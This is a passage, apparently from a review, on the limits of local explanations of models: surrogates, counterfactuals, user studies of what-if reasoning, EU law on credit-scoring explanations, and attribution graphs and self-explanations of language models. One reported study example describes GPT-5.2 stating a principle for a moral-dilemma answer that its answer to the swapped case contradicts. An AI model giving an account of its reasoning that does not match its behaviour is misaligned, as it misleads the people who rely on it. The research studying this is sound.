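This model is linear, so a linear surrogate could match it exactly for every input. Each additional dollar of salary raises the total by 1 if the balance stays the same, but by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 if savings rise too. The statement "with the same balance, you would need $25,000 more" would be true, but the person would still aim for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

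The side effects can also lower the person's score. If the bank's model behaved like surrogate A and the applicant's better-paid job required a £2,000 loan for a car, her score would change by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the right input for comparison in three steps, here for the person with the $75,000 salary.

1. Work out what is particular to this person. Saving 30 per cent of the salary accounts for $22,500 of the balance, so the other $2,500 comes from elsewhere.
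2. Set the variable the person acts on to its new value, a salary of $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The analyst then runs the model on the result. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the intended input only if none of those features affects another. Some features can change only as a side effect. For instance, a person cannot set their own credit score, but it may rise if their savings do.

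They also compared the two approaches on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as a risk, the usual method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. For 50 rejected people, the usual recommendations required on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with a logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree.

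These figures depend on how Karimi and colleagues measured effort, and on a causal model that they partly assumed and partly estimated from the data. They call relying on a causal model their main limitation, because the true one is rarely known. But an applicant who changes one feature and expects the rest to stay the same is also making a causal assumption, and often a less plausible one.

If the analyst knows roughly what else would change, a surrogate may still help, but it has to be faithful at the input that includes all the changes, not just the higher income.

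### The score and the outcome

A change that improves the model's score also may not improve the real outcome. A surrogate could accurately reproduce the bladder cancer model's lower predicted risk for a higher tumour stage, but that wouldn't show that a more advanced tumour protects against recurrence.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine when changing a feature in a model reveals a real cause. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone enters higher sales, although ice cream does not cause drowning. They prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect in the model exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome, but only under strong conditions. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, and every dependence in the data must reflect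 the causal structure. No feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and the data must include all of the outcome's direct causes.

If some causes are missing but the data contain traces of them, the test can wrongly identify other features as causes. If a missing cause has left no trace among the features, Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading. A bank can hardly meet these conditions, because people also default for reasons no application form records, such as an illness that begins after the loan. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that income has some effect on repayment, not how much an extra £2,000 would change this applicant's chance of repaying.

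## Do people notice when a question goes beyond the explanation?

Readers check whether an explanation covers a change only if they realize it might not. In user studies, most people could read what an explanation showed, but many drew conclusions it did not support.

Researchers often measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an explanation for one input and then predict the output for a changed version of that input, which directly tests what-if reasoning.

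### Rules compared with linear explanations

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors, if-then rules that almost guarantee a prediction, they ran a forward simulation test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second, and after each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They were to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In two further tasks, they saw one explanation and predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about a picture.

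The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were right and the percentage of cases they answered, before and after an explanation.

| Task | Right: no explanation | Right: LIME | Right: anchor | Answered: no explanation | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Reoffending | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
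| Picture 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Participants mostly knew when to say "I don't know" with anchors, but with LIME they answered far more often and were usually less accurate. On the first picture, LIME's explanation nearly doubled the share of questions they felt confident about, but their answers were slightly less accurate than with no explanation. Participants were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 29 with LIME.

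Ribeiro and his co-authors attribute the errors to uncertainty about which inputs an explanation covers. In a film review that contains "not bad", LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader might assume that "not" also counts as positive in a review that contains "not good". Even if a model is close to linear near the explained input, people may misjudge which other inputs count as near.

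Participants predicted more cases correctly in total with LIME than with anchors. For the income data, they got roughly 61 per cent of all cases right with LIME and 43 per cent with an anchor, estimated by multiplying the two percentages. But they were wrong about 28 per cent of cases with LIME and none with an anchor. Anchors are the better choice for someone who will act on the answer and can get it another way if the rule does not apply.

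The study was small, and its results varied a lot. After a second explanation, accuracy on the income data was 89.9 per cent with LIME and 87.4 per cent with anchors, while on the reoffending data it was 72.9 per cent with LIME and 95.8 per cent with anchors. The test cases were also other people's records rather than altered versions of the explained record.

### Predicting the output for a changed input

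Hase and Bansal (2020) wrote in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that, as far as they knew, they were the first to measure counterfactual simulation for machine learning models. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, and about half of the responses came from this test. Participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted which class the model would assign to the altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction, so guessing would be right half the time.

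Participants were right 63 per cent of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 5.3 percentage points (margin of error 10.6) and anchors by 5.7 (margin of error 7.9). LIME could have helped by almost 16 points or not at all. Only one method, which shows a similar known case, gave a clear improvement, of 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6). For tabular data alone, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 points, but this figure combines forward and counterfactual simulation. Participants also had to answer every question, so they could not benefit from seeing that an anchor did not apply.

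One test item was a review that the model classed as positive, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classed it as negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not cover the altered version. LIME had a baseline of 0.91 and gave each of the three replaced words a weight below 0.04. If those words were missing, the surrogate's output would still be above 0.8, and the surrogate has no term for replacing one word with another. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen an explanation.

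Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. The ratings did not predict whether participants would be right about the altered input. On tabular data, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can use it to answer what-if questions.

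More interaction did not help much either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the predictions and explanations change before the test. Their accuracy was still only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve it, even when the model was linear. A linear model's coefficients are right for every input, so the explanations cannot have failed there because they covered too few inputs.

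An explanation that follows the model too closely can make what-if predictions worse. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) invented a function with a straight trend and small waves on top. They presented it as a health risk score for aliens so that participants would have no prior knowledge of it. Participants predicted whether the score would go up or down when one measurement changed. Some saw explanations that followed the local slope of the waves, and others saw explanations that followed the trend.

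Among the better-performing half of participants, those who saw the trend did best because, as with the kernel width, a slope that is right for a tiny change can have the wrong sign for a larger one. Across all participants, however, the trend explanation was significantly better than only one of the three alternatives. Each group had about ten people, and the researchers deliberately included test questions on which simulated users had shown the effect, so the effect may be smaller in general.

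Recent studies have varied the format of these tests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests how well people predict an output after seeing heatmaps at four levels of accuracy, from 55 to 100 per cent overlap with the part of the input that determines it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to explanations of language models.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a language model plays a reader with limited technical knowledge and predicts from SHAP values whether a change would make the output higher, lower or similar. The reader may not answer "cannot tell", although a SHAP value generally does not determine which way the output would move if the feature changed. Such a test can measure how often the reader is right, but not whether the reader notices that the explanation does not contain the answer.

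### Reading more than the explanation contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease: a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how two features affect one person's prediction, a counterfactual, and the structure of the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements, only one of which the explanation settled, as true, false or "cannot infer".

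The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain exactly, so wrong answers came from how people read the explanations rather than from errors in them.

When the explanation settled a statement, 85 per cent of answers were right with the map, 68 per cent with feature importance, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model's structure. When it did not, the best result was 39 per cent, with the counterfactual. Guessing among three options would give 33 per cent. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

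People most often read too much into feature importance, though not significantly more often than into the model's structure. The what-if statement in question was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed how much the model relied on each feature overall, but not whether higher values raised or lowered that risk. Some participants may have answered from what they already knew about diabetes.

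Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easily misread. This is plausible, but they compared only four types of explanation, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

Participants who misread feature importance were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. The same was true for the model's structure, but there was no significant difference for the other two types. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who judged it correctly were more confident than those who didn't. A reader's confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to whether she is right when the question is within the explanation's scope, but it may mislead her outside that scope.

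### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out how such misreadings arise. The participants looked at a model's score for someone who had asked for a higher credit card limit. They saw SHAP values, a counterfactual and ICE curves, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

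When the explanation didn't contain the answer, participants rarely said so. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption. Four of the nine took the sign or size of a SHAP value as evidence of what would happen if the feature increased. One of them reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and had to increase. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves and assumed that one applicant's curves also held for others.

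The participants then saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. Many kept using the one they found most intuitive. If another explanation seemed to agree with their reading, they took it as confirmation, and if it did not, some ignored it. Next, they used a chatbot that replied to each question with a suitable explanation. Misreadings often persisted because the chatbot did not tell them why the earlier explanation could not answer the question. One participant read about SHAP values and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones.

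### A tool that states the scope

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built a chatbot that also corrects the misreading. It works in four steps.

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that, using a prepared description of what each type of explanation shows, how it works and what it leaves out.
3. If not, it tells the user so and gives the reason.
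4. It presents an explanation that does answer the question.

The online test had 316 participants, in groups of 51 to 54. Each group saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. One third of the participants had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, one third had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and one third had the full chatbot. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

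| Support before the test | SHAP values | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the scope | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All differences within each column are statistically significant. Participants also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. For SHAP values, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 68 per cent to 79 per cent with the scope statement and 80 per cent with the full version.

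Even with the full version, participants missed more than a third of the questions that went beyond the explanation. They took the test straight after using the chatbot, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so part of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

The finding that additional explanations alone don't reliably correct a misreading is based on the nine interviews, because no group in the online test received them without a statement of scope.

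### Ways of stating the range

The chatbot describes each type of explanation in general terms, for instance by saying that an ICE curve does not measure a feature's importance. A local surrogate also needs a range for the individual case. Its coefficients give a direction and size for each change, so a general description of linear explanations would probably include "what if my limit were higher?" among the questions they can answer. Whether the answer is right for a £5,000 increase depends on the faithful region, which the analyst has to work out for each applicant, for instance from ICE curves or with one of the methods that compute a box.

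Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limitation at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. They prefer to state the relevant limit when someone asks a question that goes beyond it. They also draw on research into misconceptions, which found that corrections work better when they both explain why a belief is wrong and give the right answer.

For the applicant with the credit card, a reply on this pattern could be: "This explanation only covers changes of up to £1,580 in your limit. Beyond that, further increases help less and eventually lower your score. If your limit were £5,000 higher, your score would be 0.40, the same as now." For the same increase, the surrogate alone would have predicted a score of 0.90.

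Readers cannot question a printed explanation, so it has to state the range for each coefficient and what must stay the same. The anchors study suggests that people might respect such conditions, since participants mostly avoided making predictions when a rule did not apply. This may not carry over to linear explanations, because people can still calculate a number from a coefficient outside its range, whereas an anchor gives no prediction when it does not apply. None of these studies tested a linear explanation with a stated range.

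Stating the scope can also make people rate an explanation lower. In the online test, participants who saw SHAP values with only the scope statement rated them as less detailed than participants who saw them without it. Adding the statement together with a suitable explanation did not have this effect. A bank that chooses its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave out the scope statement if it offered nothing else with it.

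### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can ask to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

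The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it.

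For credit scoring, the Court wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court does not require this what-if statement, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

Under the judgment, the explanation has to describe what the company actually applied. The judgment does not mention surrogate models, but a bank applies the target model, not the surrogate. So the surrogate's coefficient can describe the effect of a variation only where the two models agree closely enough for the claim in question.

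Suppose the bank in the credit card example were in the EU and told the applicant in a letter that it would have approved her with a limit £1,400 higher. The surrogate's score reaches the approval threshold of 0.54 at that point, but the model's score is 0.50, so the bank would still have refused her. The surrogate's score is within the tolerance of 0.05 of the model's, but it is too close to the threshold to support a claim about the decision. If the applicant used the letter to contest the refusal, she would be relying on a false explanation.

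The bank has little reason to take that risk, because it can run its own model on the changed data and report the result. The Austrian court's appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. These intervals would show a customer how far an entry could change without affecting her score. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

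Even a correct statement of this kind describes only how the past decision would have differed with other data. It does not guarantee that the applicant will succeed if she raises her limit and applies again, because other entries may have changed by then and the bank may be using a newer model.

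## Do explanations of language models have the same limit?

An explanation of a language model can also be correct for one input and wrong for a slightly different one. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic explain individual outputs with *attribution graphs*, which they compute from a simplified copy of the model built for a single prompt. This copy is a local surrogate, though the what-if statements it supports are about changes inside the model, not changes to the prompt.

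Most people ask the model to explain its answer. Readers then use the written explanation to predict what the model would answer if the question were different, as they would use a surrogate, although the explanation isn't one.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each layer of the models they study has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Building the graph takes five steps.

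1. The researchers train a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates the MLPs. It does so with millions of *features*, of which only about a hundred or two are active at any token. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6".
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder. For an 18-layer model, this copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.
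3. They run the original model on one prompt and freeze some quantities at the values they take there. These are the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the numbers between layers.
4. For each layer and token, they add the gap between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output as a constant.
5. They compute how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and keep the most important connections.

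After the fourth step, the copy's output on this prompt exactly matches the original's. The match is not evidence that the copy works the same way, because the constants correct for the transcoder's errors, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the constants are specific to that input.

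Freezing makes the connections between features linear. If feature s has the activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature t has the weight $w_{s \to t}$, the graph shows

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The total input to feature t is the sum of these terms, as in a linear surrogate. As a what-if statement, this means that switching off s would directly lower the input to t by $A_{s \to t}$. Downstream features may then switch on or off, and the graph normally omits features that are inactive on the prompt.

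Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. Suppose, for example, that the transcoder's output is always 20 per cent too low. On the prompt, the MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder's is 8, so the constant is 2. If suppressing an earlier feature cuts the MLP's output to 5, the transcoder gives 4 and the copy gives 4 + 2 = 6. The copy therefore predicts a fall of 4, but the real fall is 5.

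Editing the prompt changes the attention patterns and the constants, so it requires a new graph. Even for the original prompt, the graph can leave out an important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answered B because of a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph does not show why the model picked that option over the others, because attention made the selection and the method takes attention as given. The graph therefore doesn't help predict what would happen if 1945 were option C.

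### Testing the graph in the real model

To test a graph, the researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether the effects match. One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently output 98 instead of 95. As the graph implied, the last digit changed and the approximate size did not. The model seemed to have added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The graph could be used to predict which part of the answer would change, but not the new answer.

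These tests are more lenient than they may appear. The researchers often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They kept attention frozen in the original model too, which they acknowledge nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects match the graph. The tests therefore mainly check whether the indirect effects match, for instance whether suppressing A weakens C when A acts on C only through B.

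Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation with the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports claims that one feature matters more than another, but not claims about the direction or size of an effect, because the comparison ignores signs and uses only ranks. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable agreement for an image generator in a similar test. It also reports the test in the original model, since a graph can describe the copy correctly and still mispredict the original.

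A stricter test makes the same change in both the copy and the original and compares the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded across layers, and the effects diverged much more in size than in direction. A graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's effects a few layers later than about its effect on a distant output. These figures are averages, and a graph does not come with a faithful region showing how large a change it covers.

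In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran a larger evaluation that left attention free to change, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They grouped the features in each graph by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". Then they suppressed one prompt's concepts, amplified another's and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model should name the capital of a different state after this intervention. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers.

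The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model switched to the intended answer.

| Question | Grouped features, fixed settings | Grouped features, best settings | Random features, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 6.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First names of painters | 4.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The large gap between grouped and random features shows that the groups carry information about the answer. But to find the best settings, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of concepts for each pair and searched for the right strength when the default failed. A what-if statement has to specify the change in advance, so the first column is closer to what a reader could have predicted.

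Removing the original answer by suppressing certain features is weak evidence for a graph, because almost any large disturbance can make a model lose its answer. With fixed settings, the original answer disappeared in 93 per cent of the state capital pairs with grouped features and in 83 per cent with random ones. For the other three question types, random features removed it more often than grouped ones did. Testing whether the model produces a particular new answer is more informative.

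A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs through different steps from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps. The transcoder replaced these steps with parallel one-step shortcuts. A graph of the shortcuts could wrongly imply that suppressing an intermediate step has no effect. This resembles the surrogates that agree on every real applicant but disagree about a rise in income alone, and in both cases only an intervention can reveal the difference.

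### Testing a model's own explanation

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) had already tested feature attributions by changing the text given to question-answering models. One model correctly answered yes to a question about two films, both documentaries. Two attribution methods highlighted the word "documentary" in each film's description, so a reader would expect a different answer if one of the films were a romance. But when the researchers replaced one or both of the words with "romance", the model still answered yes every time. They proposed judging attribution methods by whether attributions for the original example alone can predict such results.

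In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that language models write about their own answers. They compare these explanations to LIME and SHAP, as simpler descriptions of how a model behaves around one input. The test is similar to Hase and Bansal's, but a second language model, the predictor, replaces the human participants. For example, after the first model has answered whether a patient has heart disease, the predictor tries to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

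The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is 10/30, or 33 per cent. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

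Mayne and colleagues took the altered questions from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas. They turned each row into a short description, with numbers such as age given as ranges. For each case, they looked for others in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This keeps the alterations realistic and includes changes to two features at once.

They kept the altered questions close to the originals because a distant question tests what the predictor knows about the model's other beliefs. In an example from earlier work, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the predictor also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs to predict its answer.

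One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent, equivalent to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. The average score was 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset but 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

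Much of the benefit remains when a different model writes the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, such as from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. The scores fell in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But around nine tenths of the gain remained, so a predictor seems to benefit mostly from any sensible account of why a model might give that answer. Such an account is least useful when a model behaves unusually, which is when a reader most needs a correct explanation.

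### Where the comparison with tables breaks down

A bank can state that an explanation covers changes of up to £1,580 in a credit limit, but changes to a text have no such scale. Adding the word "no" before "chest pain" may reverse a diagnosis, while rewording the whole text may leave the medical facts unchanged.

A model can also process two texts differently even when their meanings are similar. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that the wording of a prompt influences which internal pathways a model uses, even when people consider the task the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found more consistency across prompts in attribution graphs for concepts such as toxicity. The graphs shared a core of features but differed outside it. A reader cannot tell from one graph which parts belong to that core.

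Mayne and colleagues could count the differences between texts because the texts came from tables. The count ignores the size of a change, so moving a patient to the next age range counts as much as moving them up by several. This method can't be used on ordinary conversations because they have no columns to compare.

Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because the analyst changes a feature's activation, which is a number. They could reduce it in small steps and record where the copy and the original model diverge, as with a surrogate and an ICE curve.

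A written explanation has no numerical output g(x), so there is no gap |f(x) − g(x)| to record. For example, "The patient's age was the deciding factor" does not give a prediction for a patient ten years older. A reader has to infer one, and two readers may disagree. The NSG score therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor that reads it, which is why Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors.

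A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score only 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for predictors given the model's explanations. Anyone who checks a what-if statement by asking the altered question should therefore ask it several times. If it is a yes-or-no question, they can count the answers. Mayne and colleagues say that how to score predictions of longer, free-form answers is still an open problem.
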